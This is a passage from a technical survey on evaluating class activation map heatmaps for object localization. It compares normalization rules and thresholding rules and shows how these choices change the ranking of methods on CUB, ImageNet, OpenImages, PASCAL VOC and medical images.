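| HaS | 60.6 | 65.4 | 58.1 | 67.9 |
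| ACoL | 60.0 | 59.7 | 59.9 | 61.8 |
| SPG | 57.5 | 59.2 | 56.2 | 61.7 |
| ADL | 61.1 | 63.4 | 59.7 | 63.9 |
| CutMix | 60.8 | 64.1 | 59.9 | 66.8 |

Under min-max normalization, no later method beats CAM by more than 0.01 points. Under max normalization, HaS beats CAM by 3.0 points and CutMix beats it by 1.8. Under IVR, those leads grow to 3.6 and 2.5. HaS gains from switching from min-max to IVR on all three networks (8.1 points with VGG, 7.2 with InceptionV3 and 6.6 with ResNet50), so the gain is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. CAM gains 3.2 points from the same switch, which is more than any later method gained over CAM under min-max.

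The changes are smaller on ImageNet, which also uses MaxBoxAccV2, and on OpenImages, which uses pixel average precision. Normalization affects even pixel average precision because that score ranks pixels from different images together.

| Dataset and method | Min-max | Max | PaS | IVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CAM | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.6 | 64.2 |
| ImageNet, HaS | 62.6 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
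| ImageNet, CutMix | 62.2 | 63.4 | 63.3 | 63.8 |
| OpenImages, CAM | 60.0 | 61.4 | 57.2 | 60.6 |
| OpenImages, HaS | 57.4 | 59.2 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| OpenImages, CutMix | 59.5 | 61.3 | 57.1 | 60.4 |

On ImageNet, no later method leads CAM by more than 0.2 points under any rule. On OpenImages, the six methods rank in the same order under all four rules, with CAM first. So the choice of normalization changes the scores on all three datasets, but it substantially affects the comparison with CAM only on CUB.

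No normalization rule is best in every case. Max normalization gives the best scores on OpenImages for every method except ACoL, and Kim and colleagues link this to how the extremes vary. With VGG, the standard deviation of the maxima was 18 times that of the minima on OpenImages, compared with 11 times on CUB and 12 times on ImageNet. IVR has less to correct when the minima vary relatively little.

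### How much PaS gains at a fixed threshold

PaS does worse than min-max normalization on CUB for all six methods. This is surprising because Bae and colleagues reported that, with VGG16 and a fixed threshold, PaS alone raised CAM's GT-known localization from 53.68% to 65.90% on CUB and from 59.65% to 62.08% on ImageNet.

The two studies trained different networks and used different box scores, so their numbers cannot be directly subtracted. But the gain on CUB probably came largely from a better-placed threshold. If a method's boxes are too small, replacing the maximum with a lower reference value or lowering τ enlarges them. Comparing each rule at its own best τ therefore leaves only the part of the gain that a lower τ cannot reproduce.

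Bae and colleagues anticipated this objection and also reported pixel average precision on OpenImages, where CAM improved by 1.5 to 2.9 points. But that test combined PaS with their two other techniques. One changes how the network averages feature maps during training, and the other, negative weight clamping, sets negative classifier weights to zero when making the heatmap. When Kim and colleagues tested PaS without them, it lowered CAM's score on OpenImages by 2.8 points, so the improvement Bae and colleagues reported probably came from the other two techniques.

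### Whether later methods improve on CAM

Kim and colleagues' main table does not support their conclusion that, contrary to the earlier re-evaluation, every method after CAM beats it on CUB. HaS and CutMix beat CAM's 64.3 under IVR, the rule they recommend for CUB, but ADL (63.9), ACoL (61.8) and SPG (61.7) do not. ADL beats CAM under max normalization, while ACoL and SPG trail CAM under all four rules.

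The statement is closer to true with negative weight clamping. Under IVR, CAM then scores 67.45 on CUB, below HaS (72.67), CutMix (72.04), SPG (70.14) and ADL (68.63), and about the same as ACoL (67.42).

Clamping also supports the low-outlier explanation. The feature maps that CAM adds up contain no negative values, so a negative value in the heatmap can only come from a negative weight. Clamping removes those weights, so it should also remove the large advantage of max normalization over min-max on CUB, and it does. The advantage falls from 4.8 points to −0.2 for HaS and from 3.3 to −0.4 for CutMix. Clamping also raises scores more than any change of normalization rule does. For example, CutMix under min-max rises from 60.8 to 71.0. But clamping changes more than the heatmap's scale, because it discards evidence against the class and can reorder the pixels.

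Choe and colleagues had also rerun their comparison with max normalization but reached the opposite conclusion from Kim and colleagues. Only CutMix beat CAM overall, by 0.2 points. The next table shows both sets of results under max normalization as differences from CAM in points, with the figure from Choe and colleagues first in each cell. The overall averages for Kim and colleagues are calculated from their published means.

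| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaS | −1.1 / +0.1 | +0.5 / +3.0 | −2.1 / −2.2 | −0.9 / +0.3 |
| ACoL | −4.2 / −2.6 | −7.0 / −2.7 | −4.9 / −5.6 | −5.4 / −3.6 |
| SPG | −0.5 / −0.5 | +0.2 / −3.1 | −0.9 / −1.0 | −0.4 / −1.5 |
| ADL | +0.1 / +0.1 | −1.2 / +1.0 | −3.7 / −3.6 | −1.6 / −0.8 |
| CutMix | −0.1 / −0.1 | +1.1 / +1.8 | −0.2 / −0.1 | +0.2 / +0.5 |

Most of the disagreement comes from how the maps are scored and whether results are averaged across datasets. On CUB, Choe and colleagues compared maps with object masks by pixel average precision, while Kim and colleagues compared boxes. HaS and CutMix beat CAM on both scores, but SPG does so only on masks and ADL only on boxes. Kim and colleagues also draw their conclusion from CUB alone, where the gains are largest. In their results, HaS leads CAM by 3.0 points on CUB but by only 0.3 points averaged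 over all three datasets, because it does worse than CAM on OpenImages.

On ImageNet, where both studies used MaxBoxAccV2, their scores for CAM, SPG, ADL and CutMix agree to within a tenth of a point, but their scores for HaS differ by 1.2 points and those for ACoL by about 1.6. Under min-max normalization, the two studies also agreed on HaS. Neither paper explains these differences, which are larger than any method's lead over CAM on ImageNet in either study.

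HaS and CutMix still improve on CAM for photographs of birds when the normalization handles low outliers, though the size of the gain depends on whether the target is a box or a mask. They show no comparable gain on the two more varied datasets.

### The labels behind IVR

IVR has a setting, the percentile p, that max and min-max normalization lack. Kim and colleagues chose p using labelled images held out from the test set. They tried a range of values with CAM, took the best one for each network and dataset, and reused it for the other methods. On CUB the best values were 45 for VGG and 60 for both ResNet50 and InceptionV3. On ImageNet they were 25 for VGG, 30 for ResNet50 and 35 for InceptionV3.

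Since p = 0 gives min-max normalization, the search over p could only match or improve on min-max for the tuning images. Part of IVR's advantage therefore comes from having one more setting to fit. The extra setting cannot explain why HaS and CutMix overtake CAM on CUB, because p was chosen to suit CAM. HaS and CutMix also lead CAM under max normalization, which has nothing to tune.

Choosing a high percentile also involves an assumption about the object's size. With p = 60 and τ at zero or above, the region can hold at most about 40% of the image's pixels, although the box around it can be larger. This limit may suit pictures of single birds better than other pictures. On the OpenImages tuning set, every increase of p from zero made the score worse. Kim and colleagues still used p = 5 for the OpenImages results, where it did slightly better than min-max on the test images.

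### Weak maps and images without the object

Rescaling each map separately also removes the difference between a strong response and a weak one. Pang and Zhao (2026), in *From Formulas to Protocols*, measured the effect on artificial maps made from 300 known masks. One kind had sharp outlines but low confidence, with values of 0.4 to 0.6 on the object. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, its mean IoU was 0.380, the lowest of four kinds. After min-max normalization, it was 0.792, the highest, because the rescaled values exceeded the threshold.

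Whether that is an improvement depends on the images that contain no object, which made up 60 of the 300. Before normalization, every prediction on these images was correctly empty. Min-max normalization always raises the highest pixel to 1, so it turned background noise into a detection. The main scores don't reflect this change, because an empty image scores 0 even when the prediction is also empty. If a correct empty prediction scored 1, normalization would still help the low-confidence maps (from 0.580 to 0.792), but it would lower the scores of the other three kinds, including the previous leader, which would fall from 0.900 to 0.730.

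Localization benchmarks avoid the problem because every test image contains the object, but new images may not. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a concept appears in an image, therefore takes its lower and upper bounds from sample images with and without the concept, and uses the same bounds for every map of that concept. Compared with these shared bounds, scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum gave similar overlap on images that contained the concept but much higher values on images that did not. For displaying heatmaps, *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) likewise recommends dividing every map in a set by the same number, and prefers the set's 99th percentile to its maximum to limit the effect of outliers.

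*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of heatmap methods on several kinds of network, still applies per-image min-max scaling to every map, after taking absolute values, so that differences in scale do not affect the scores. Unlike the four rules, taking absolute values changes the order of the pixels, because it treats evidence against a class as evidence for it. In the altered map A, the corner pixel at −1 would tie with the peak of the object.

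## Rules for choosing the threshold

Researchers set the cutoff between object and background at a fixed fraction of a map's maximum or range, or base it on the map's total, its mean, a count of its pixels, or the way its values fall into two groups. The choice can matter as much as the heatmap method. When Fong and Vedaldi (2017) compared three rules on ImageNet in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, their own method ranked first of four under one rule and last under another.

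### Six rules

In the table below, s is a pixel's value and μ is the mean of the map. For the last two rules, group 1 is the pixels above the cutoff and group 0 is the rest. Each group has a share w of the pixels, a mean m and a variance σ².

| Rule | Pixels it keeps | Property of the map it adapts to |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | s ≥ τ · max, or s ≥ min + τ (max − min) | the peak, and in the second form also the minimum |
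| Share of energy | the highest pixels that together hold a share α of the map's total | how concentrated the values are |
| Multiple of the mean | s ≥ α · μ | the average level |
| Share of pixels | the highest p per cent of pixels | only the order of the pixels |
| Otsu's method | s ≥ t, where t minimizes w₁σ₁² + w₀σ₀² | how the values divide into two groups |
| Bayesian rule | s ≥ (m₁ + m₀)/2 + σ²/(m₁ − m₀) · ln(w₀/w₁) | the means, common spread and sizes of the two groups |

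"Energy" here means the sum of the map's values. The first four rules require choosing a setting (τ, α or p), usually one value for the whole dataset. Otsu's method has no such setting; it tries every possible cutoff and picks the one that minimizes the variance within the two groups, which is equivalent to maximizing w₁w₀(m₁ − m₀)².

As with normalization, the first four rules could all give the same regions on a single image with suitable settings. Their benchmark scores differ because each rule has to use one setting for every image, so a rule scores well if the right setting varies little between images.

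Normalizing the map also affects some rules more than others. A rule that keeps a fixed share of pixels depends only on the order of their values, so rescaling that preserves this order can't change the region. Otsu's method keeps the same pixels under all four normalization rules described earlier, because each only multiplies the map by a positive number and shifts it. Multiplying the map this way doesn't affect the energy and mean rules, but shifting it does.

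Maps A and B from the first worked example show how much the results can differ between rules. The object is the central 6 × 6 square of a 10 × 10 image, and the maps are used in their original form, without shifting the minimum to zero.

| Rule and setting | IoU of A | IoU of B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, τ = 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Fixed value, τ = 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 60% of the energy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
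| 1 × the mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 36% of the pixels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Otsu's method | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The mean rule works here because B, the broader map, has the higher mean, 0.40 against 0.202. The cutoff rises with the mean and is in the right place for both maps. The energy rule also succeeds, but only narrowly. Shifting A's minimum to zero removes the background's part of the total, so 60% of the energy fits into the central 4 × 4 square, which gives an IoU of 0.44. The pixel-share rule works because the share was chosen knowing that the object fills 36% of the image.

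Otsu's method fails on A because it selects only the four peak pixels instead of the whole object. The quantity it maximizes is 0.027 if the upper group is those four pixels, 0.023 if it is the central 4 × 4 square and 0.018 if it is the whole object. The object's dimmer pixels are also above the background, but the peak pixels are so much higher that separating them reduces the spread within the two groups most. The method could fail in the same way on a map with a sharp peak on an animal's head.

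### Fong and Vedaldi's comparison

Fong and Vedaldi fitted boxes on about 50,000 ImageNet validation images and counted a box as wrong if its IoU was below 0.5. They used three rules to set the threshold: a fixed value on maps rescaled to the range 0 to 1, a share of the map's energy, and a multiple of the map's mean. For each method and rule, they searched for the best setting on held-out images.

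Four of the methods they compared are enough to show the effect. Their own method, the mask, learns the smallest region that sharply lowers the class score when blurred. The gradient method scores each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the class score. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Excitation backpropagation passes a signal for the class back through the network and multiplies it by each layer's activations. The table gives error rates in per cent, with the rank among these four in brackets.

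| Method | Fixed value | Share of energy | Multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 44.0 (1) | 43.1 (2) | 43.2 (4) |
| Gradient | 46.0 (2) | 43.9 (3) | 41.7 (2) |
| Excitation backpropagation | 46.1 (3) | 38.7 (1) | 39.0 (1) |
| Guided backpropagation | 50.2 (4) | 47.0 (4) | 42.0 (3) |

The mask drops from first to last because the other methods improve while its own error hardly changes. Excitation backpropagation improves by more than seven points when the rule changes from a fixed value to a share of energy, and guided backpropagation improves by more than eight under the mean rule. With this many images, chance accounts for only a few tenths of a point, so these larger changes are real, but the 0.1-point gap between the gradient and excitation backpropagation under the value rule is a tie.

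The best settings suggest why the methods respond so differently. Under the energy rule, the gradient did best when the threshold kept the strongest pixels that together held 10% of the total, and the mask did best at 95%. The gradient spreads weak responses over the whole picture, so much of its total lies off the object. The learned mask puts nearly all of its total into one compact region that already stands out clearly, so a better rule can improve its result only a little.

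Some of the differences may come from the coarse search for thresholds. Fong and Vedaldi tried fixed values and energy shares in steps of 0.05, and multiples of the mean in steps of 0.5. Guided backpropagation's best fixed value was 0.05, the lowest setting above zero, so a finer search might have found a better one and reduced its apparent gain from the mean rule. The mask's best multiple of the mean was 0.5, also the lowest setting above zero, which makes its last place, 1.2 points behind guided backpropagation, less certain. Fong and Vedaldi also recalculated the mean-rule errors of the other three methods with code from the excitation backpropagation paper. Neither the coarse search nor the recalculation explains excitation backpropagation's lead under the energy rule, where its best setting (0.60) was well inside the range.

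Some comparisons don't depend on the rule. The mask beat Grad-CAM under all three rules, and it also beat occlusion, which covers patches of the image and records how much the class score drops. Grad-CAM's error stayed between 47.5% and 48.1%.

Later papers could use one column of this table without the others. *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used only the mean rule and took the errors of rival methods from Fong and Vedaldi. In its table, the mask has an error of 43.2% and the gradient 41.7%; under the fixed-value rule, the mask's error would have been two points lower than the gradient's. The paper's own method has an error of 38.2%. The table omits excitation backpropagation, whose error under the same rule was less than a point higher, at 39.0%. Using one rule for every method is better than mixing rules, but the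 methods were probably not all tested on the same network, since Du and colleagues measured theirs on VGG-19 and Fong and Vedaldi mostly worked with GoogLeNet.

### A second comparison, with a stable winner

*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) reports a similar test on 2,000 ImageNet validation images, using a share of pixels instead of the share of energy. The method searches for a small change to the image that alters the classifier's decision without changing the network's intermediate responses much. The heatmap shows the size of that change at each pixel. A "guided" variant multiplies this map by the gradient.

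The table gives the share of images with a wrong box. Integrated gradients, one of the ten rival methods, adds up gradients along a path from an empty image to the real one.

| Method | Fixed value | Share of pixels | Multiple of the mean | Best rule for the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
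| Elliott and colleagues, unguided | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Elliott and colleagues, guided | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Integrated gradients leads excitation backpropagation by four points under the value rule and trails it by four under the mean rule. They tie when each method is scored with its best rule. So a paper could report a lead for either method, or a tie, from the same heatmaps.

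The guided variant, however, has the lowest error under every rule, and only the unguided variant ever ties with it. Its lead over the best rival varies with the rule, from one point under the mean rule to three under the value rule and six under the share of pixels. With 2,000 images, a one-point lead could be due to chance.

This evidence is also weaker than Fong and Vedaldi's because Elliott and colleagues found each threshold setting by grid search and mention no separate images for it. They also used the value rule when choosing their method's network layers, on 1,000 images that appear to be half of the test set. The mean rule has a slight advantage because the search covered about 210 settings for it and 20 for each of the other two rules.

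### Keeping a fixed share of pixels

If every method keeps the same number of top pixels, none can score higher just by producing a larger region. Suppose a region has K pixels, the object has G, and h pixels belong to both. The IoU is then h / (K + G − h). For a given image, K and G are the same for every method, so the ranking depends only on h. This holds when the scorer compares regions directly, but it can fail when the scorer compares boxes drawn around them, because boxes around regions of equal area can differ in size.

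This rule ignores how large the object is. If the region covers a share p of the image and the object covers a share g, their IoU is at most the smaller share divided by the larger. At p = 20%, a perfect map of an object that fills 5% of the image scores 0.25, and only objects that fill between 10% and 40% of the image can reach 0.5. In the PASCAL VOC images that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, the annotated region covers 44% of the image on average, and the limit for a region of that size is 0.45.

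Elliott and colleagues' results fit this account. Nine of the ten rival methods had a higher error with a share of pixels than with a fixed value. The ten errors were also much closer together, ranging from 0.49 to 0.52 with a share of pixels and from 0.44 to 0.55 with a fixed value. Giving every map the same area removes an unfair difference between methods, but it also removes a real one, because a map that becomes broader for large objects and narrower for small ones gets no credit for it.

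*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids the size problem by keeping the L highest points when the true region has L points. The paper concerns disturbances in electrical signals, but the rule also applies to images. With K = G = L, the IoU is h / (2L − h), so a score of 0.5 requires two thirds of the kept points to lie in the true region.

This rule has no setting to tune, and neither the scale of the map nor the size of the target distorts the comparison. But it is unusable on new data, where L is unknown, and it gives even poor maps high scores when the target is large. If the true region covers 90% of the signal, about 90% of the points selected by a random ranking are correct, and the ranking scores about 0.82. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* gives the same warning about long disturbances.

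### Computing a threshold for each image

Researchers who don't want to choose a threshold themselves can use Otsu's method. In *Winsor-CAM*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply it to their own maps and to those of every method they compare. They argue that it stands in for a person adjusting the threshold by eye, and that a fixed cutoff of 0.5 would assume a distribution of values that heatmaps may not have.

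That argument supports adapting the threshold to the map, but it doesn't show that Otsu's method chooses a good one. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) compares Otsu's method with fixed thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 on 2,847 small patches of tissue in which pathologists had marked the tumour. The heatmaps came from five methods applied to one network. The methods ranked in the same order under all three thresholds, with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that weights positions separately, in first place. Its mean IoU was 0.52 with Otsu's method, 0.56 with the 0.3 threshold, and 0.44 with the 0.7 threshold. Otsu's method was a reasonable choice on these images, but the 0.3 threshold beat it by 0.04 for all five heatmap methods.

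CheXlocalize, a benchmark of chest X-rays on which radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, also uses Otsu's method, after min-max normalization. As a check, its creators searched between 0.2 and 0.8 for the threshold that gave the best average IoU for each finding on a validation set. Switching to these thresholds did not significantly change how the heatmaps compared with a separate group of radiologists. This is good evidence for the benchmark's main conclusion, that the heatmaps generally locate findings less well than radiologists do, but weaker evidence about how the heatmap methods rank, because the gaps between them can be smaller.

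Otsu's method takes no direct account of the different sizes of object and background. Su and Yang (2024), in *A Consistency and Integration Model with Adaptive Thresholds*, start from a rule that does. They treat object pixels and background pixels as two bell-shaped distributions and look for the cutoff that misclassifies the fewest pixels. At that cutoff the two curves, each weighted by its group's share of the image, have the same height:

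w₁ · p₁(τ) = w₀ · p₀(τ)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the densities of object and background values. If both have the same variance σ², solving for τ gives the formula in the first table, which is the midpoint between the two means plus a correction for the object's size. For example, suppose the means are 0.7 and 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2. If the object fills half the image, the correction is zero and the cutoff is 0.40. If it fills a tenth, the cutoff rises to about 0.55, because there are now nine times as many background pixels as object pixels, and any of them could pass by mistake.

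Su and Yang do not use this correction as it stands. Writing τₑ for the midpoint in one image and τ₀ for the average midpoint over all images, they replace it with a simpler term:

τ = τₑ + λ (τ₀ − τₑ)

At λ = 0 each image gets its own midpoint, and at λ = 1 every image gets the same threshold, τ₀. Values in between move the thresholds of unusual images towards the average. Su and Yang justify the replacement by saying that τₑ tends to be low in images with more background, so both corrections act in the same direction. The formula does not guarantee this tendency, because the midpoint between two means does not depend on how many pixels each group has, so it would have to be true of the maps in practice.

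The rule improves results slightly. Su and Yang tested it on ImageNet with two earlier methods, TS-CAM and SCM, and their own, CIAT. All three are built on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. The figures are GT-known localization in per cent.

| Method | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-CAM | 67.3 | 68.2 | 0.9 |
| SCM | 68.8 | 69.5 | 0.7 |
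| CIAT | 71.6 | 72.1 | 0.5 |

All three methods scored worst at λ = 1, where every image has the same threshold, which supports the idea that images need different cutoffs. The adaptive rule leaves the order of the methods unchanged and helps the weakest most. But the main results table compares CIAT with the adaptive rule (72.1) to SCM with a fixed threshold (68.8), a lead of 3.3 points. The lead is 2.6 points when both use the adaptive rule, so the other 0.7 comes from applying the rule only to CIAT.

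The adaptive rule also requires choosing a setting, λ. Su and Yang plot how λ affects localization, which they measure against labelled boxes.

### Rules in papers from 2025 and 2026

Fixed thresholds are still common, but their values differ and no rule for choosing them has become standard. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), a study of radar images, sets the threshold at 45% of the maximum. Its examples show that the best of three thresholds varies from image to image, and it suggests adjusting the threshold dynamically in future work. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) treats 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as representative of what other papers use. *Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark meant to standardize such comparisons, defines its average IoU for a threshold θ, so a score is clear only if θ is reported with it.

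Papers on the same kind of image also use different thresholding rules. For chest X-rays, CheXlocalize uses Otsu's method, *LMeRAN* (2025) keeps every pixel above 0.4, and *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (2026) keeps the top 20% of pixels. The last paper compares its regions with outlines of the lungs and heart, which are large and similar in size across patients, so a fixed share of pixels suits them better than it would suit small lesions.

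*Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (2025) sets a threshold for finding defects on computer chips, where the number of defects is unknown. It lowers the threshold in small steps (for example, 64 of them), counts the separate regions at each step, and finds a stretch over which the count hardly changes. It uses the lowest threshold in that stretch as the cutoff, because below it background noise starts to appear as new regions. The rule needs no labels, but it depends on noise appearing as separate spots. Maps A and B have one region at every threshold, so the rule would keep lowering the threshold until that region covered the whole image.

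A model can also learn to predict the threshold. *AutoThreshold* (2026) does this for segmentation, where a network trained on outlined objects gives each pixel a score and a cutoff turns the scores into a mask. The paper compares the learned threshold with a fixed value of 0.5, a single value chosen on validation images, and Otsu's method applied to each image. Training such a predictor requires outlined objects, which weakly supervised localization is meant to avoid needing.

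## When moving the threshold changes the order of methods

Raising the score threshold τ shrinks every method's region and so changes its IoU. Two methods change places only if the lower-scoring one's IoU falls more slowly, or rises faster, by enough to overtake the other. In published sweeps of τ, the share of method pairs that change places ranges from almost none to nearly half. Most of that variation comes from the size of the objects, how concentrated the heatmaps are, and how far apart the methods' IoUs were to begin with.

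### Seven methods on skin lesions

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* makes the strongest claim about reordering, that the choice of threshold can "alter rankings by over 200 percentage points". The study fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell melanoma from other skin lesions and used seven methods to make heatmaps for 500 test images. It rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, applied τ, and compared the result with an outline of the lesion, without fitting a box.

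Four of the methods are versions of integrated gradients (IG). XRAI adds up IG values over regions of the image and ranks the regions. LIME hides random combinations of image segments and fits a linear model to the effect on the prediction. The table gives the mean IoU, with the rank in brackets.

| Method | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | Change from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 (1) | 0.233 (1) | 0.148 (2) | −47% |
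| SmoothGrad IG | 0.198 (2) | 0.110 (4) | 0.054 (4) | −73% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 (3) | 0.127 (3) | 0.067 (3) | −64% |
| LIME | 0.157 (4) | 0.157 (2) | 0.157 (1) | 0% |
| Guided IG | 0.151 (5) | 0.079 (5) | 0.041 (6) | −73% |
| Blur IG | 0.143 (6) | 0.079 (6) | 0.047 (5) | −67% |
| Vanilla IG | 0.090 (7) | 0.042 (7) | 0.020 (7) | −78% |

Of the 21 pairs among the seven methods, five reverse order between τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.7. Three of the five involve LIME, which rises from fourth to first although its own score does not change.

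LIME's IoU is the same to four decimal places at all three thresholds, probably because its output was already a mask of selected segments. A map with only two values would give a constant score. The study attributes the constant score to LIME's use of image segments, but that can't be the whole explanation. Segments with different weights would drop out one by one as τ rose, and XRAI, which also works with whole regions, loses almost half of its IoU. If LIME's output was already a mask, the table compares six methods at varying thresholds with one method whose cutoff was fixed beforehand.

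The study doesn't test the differences between methods at individual thresholds, and some of the swaps are small enough to be due to chance. LIME leads XRAI by only 0.008 at τ = 0.7. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad IG are within 0.014 of each other at both ends of the threshold range, and so are Guided IG and Blur IG. LIME moves much further relative to SmoothGrad IG, from 0.042 behind to 0.103 ahead.

The figure of "over 200 percentage points" comes from comparing each method's summary score over 19 thresholds with its IoU at one threshold. The study expresses the difference as a percentage of that IoU. Vanilla IG's summary score of 0.061 is 32.9% below its IoU at τ = 0.3 and 202.7% above its IoU at τ = 0.7, a swing of 235.6 percentage points. The swing is so large mainly because the second percentage is relative to an IoU of only 0.020. It does not measure a change in rank, since Vanilla IG is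 last at all three thresholds, while LIME climbs three places and has a swing of zero.

### Where two score curves cross

A simplified case shows when to expect a swap. Suppose two methods centre their maps on the object, but one map is more concentrated. At a given τ, the concentrated map keeps a share a of the image, the broad map keeps a larger share b, and the object covers a share g. Assume that the smaller of any two regions always lies inside the larger, so that IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger.

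- If the object is larger than both regions, the scores are a/g and b/g, and the broad map wins.
- If the object is smaller than both, the scores are g/a and g/b, and the concentrated map wins.
- If the object's size lies between them, the scores are a/g and g/b, and the concentrated map wins when ab > g².

All three cases follow one rule: the concentrated map wins when g is less than √(ab), the geometric mean of the two areas.

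As τ rises, both regions shrink from the whole image towards nothing, so √(ab) falls from 1 towards 0 and passes g on the way. The order therefore reverses at some τ, as it did for maps A and B in the first worked example. The reversal matters for a benchmark if it happens at a threshold that researchers use. The larger the object, the lower the τ at which the order reverses.

For example, suppose the concentrated map keeps 20%, 10% and 5% of the image at τ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the broad map keeps 50%, 30% and 15%. Each cell gives the concentrated map's IoU first and the broad map's second.

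| Object's share of the image | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10, 0.04 | 0.20, 0.07 | 0.40, 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.50, 0.20 | 1.00, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.40, 1.00 | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.30 |

The order of the two maps changes only for the middle-sized object. The concentrated map scores higher throughout for the smallest object, and the broad map does for the largest. Real heatmaps are often off-centre and miss part of the object, so the rule can't predict their actual scores, but it can predict which kind of map gains as τ moves.

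### The effect of object size

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues provide a good test of this prediction because they scored the same ten methods on targets of very different sizes. Two of the ten are versions of their own SVD-Fusion CAM. They used 859 brain scans, in which the tumour covers 3.3% of the image on average, and 1,401 PASCAL VOC photographs, in which the annotated region covers 44%. They also reported separate scores for the 186 photographs whose object covers less than 10%. The table gives the mean IoU of five of the methods, in per cent, at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 of the maximum.

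| Method | VOC, small objects | All VOC photographs | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 29.5, 33.3, 20.8 | 42.9, 26.1, 10.6 | 16.3, 15.4, 7.3 |
| HiResCAM | 26.8, 32.6, 27.9 | 50.2, 34.8, 17.4 | 12.2, 14.4, 11.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.2, 28.5, 26.2 | 50.3, 37.7, 20.1 | 9.0, 11.8, 9.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.9, 25.4, 28.9 | 52.1, 42.8, 23.6 | 8.9, 12.8, 11.9 |
| LayerCAM | 19.8, 31.1, 32.7 | 51.9, 39.8, 20.8 | 8.0, 14.7, 15.9 |

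Of the 45 pairs among the ten methods, only one changes order between τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.7 on the full set of photographs. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, which produce broad maps, take the first two places at every threshold. On the photographs with small objects, 22 pairs change order. These photographs are a subset of the full set, and the network and methods are the same, so the difference must come from the selection of images. On the brain scans, 17 pairs change order.

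The swaps also go in the predicted direction. With small targets, the compact two-layer SVD-Fusion map ranks first at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 but eighth at 0.7, on both the scans and the photographs. On the scans, LayerCAM rises from eighth at 0.3 to third at 0.5 and first at 0.7.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues conclude that the threshold changes the scores but not their main finding, since their method leads on small targets at both 0.3 and 0.5. Their method does rank first at both thresholds, but its lead at 0.5 is small. On the small-object photographs, it beats HiResCAM by 0.7 points. (Their text names another method, at 31.2%, as the next best, but their table puts HiResCAM at 32.6%.) On the brain scans, a paired test at 0.5 found no significant difference between the two-layer map and LayerCAM (p = 0.87). The two-layer map's IoU is twice LayerCAM's at 0.3 but less than half of it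 at 0.7. A paper could therefore report a tie or a twofold lead for either method, depending on which of these three ordinary thresholds it used.

Methods can keep the same order at every threshold without that order reflecting their quality. On the full set of photographs, Grad-CAM++ has the highest IoU at all three thresholds, but its peak falls inside the annotated region on 88.2% of images, compared with 94.7% for the two-layer SVD-Fusion map. The median share of its heat inside the annotated region is also lower, at 64.5% against 78.3%. Grad-CAM++ leads on IoU because its thresholded regions are larger, and the objects are so big that all three thresholds make the regions from most maps too small.

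Whether Grad-CAM++ scores higher than the original Grad-CAM also depends on object size. On the full set, Grad-CAM++ is ahead at all three thresholds. On small objects, it is 6.3 points behind at a threshold of 0.3 and 2.7 points ahead at 0.7.

Object size can reorder methods even when τ plays no part. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* splits its summary score by lesion size. For lesions that cover up to about 7% of the image, Blur IG ranks second of seven methods and Grad-CAM sixth. For lesions that cover more than about 14%, Grad-CAM ranks third and Blur IG sixth. Grad-CAM's score rises from 0.046 to 0.171 between the two groups, while Blur IG's stays at 0.096. A benchmark with more large lesions would therefore favour Grad-CAM.

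### One method can give broad or concentrated maps

Not every method is reliably broad or reliably concentrated, so readers can't always guess how a different threshold would have changed a ranking. For example, as τ rises, LayerCAM gains on other methods on the small targets above but loses ground to them in *Region-CAM*.

That study used heatmaps to label the pixels of PASCAL VOC training images and tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The scores are IoU averaged over classes, given as percentages.

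| Method | Best threshold | Average over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 46.5 | 26.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.8 | 25.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| LayerCAM | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| Region-CAM | 60.1 | 38.4 |

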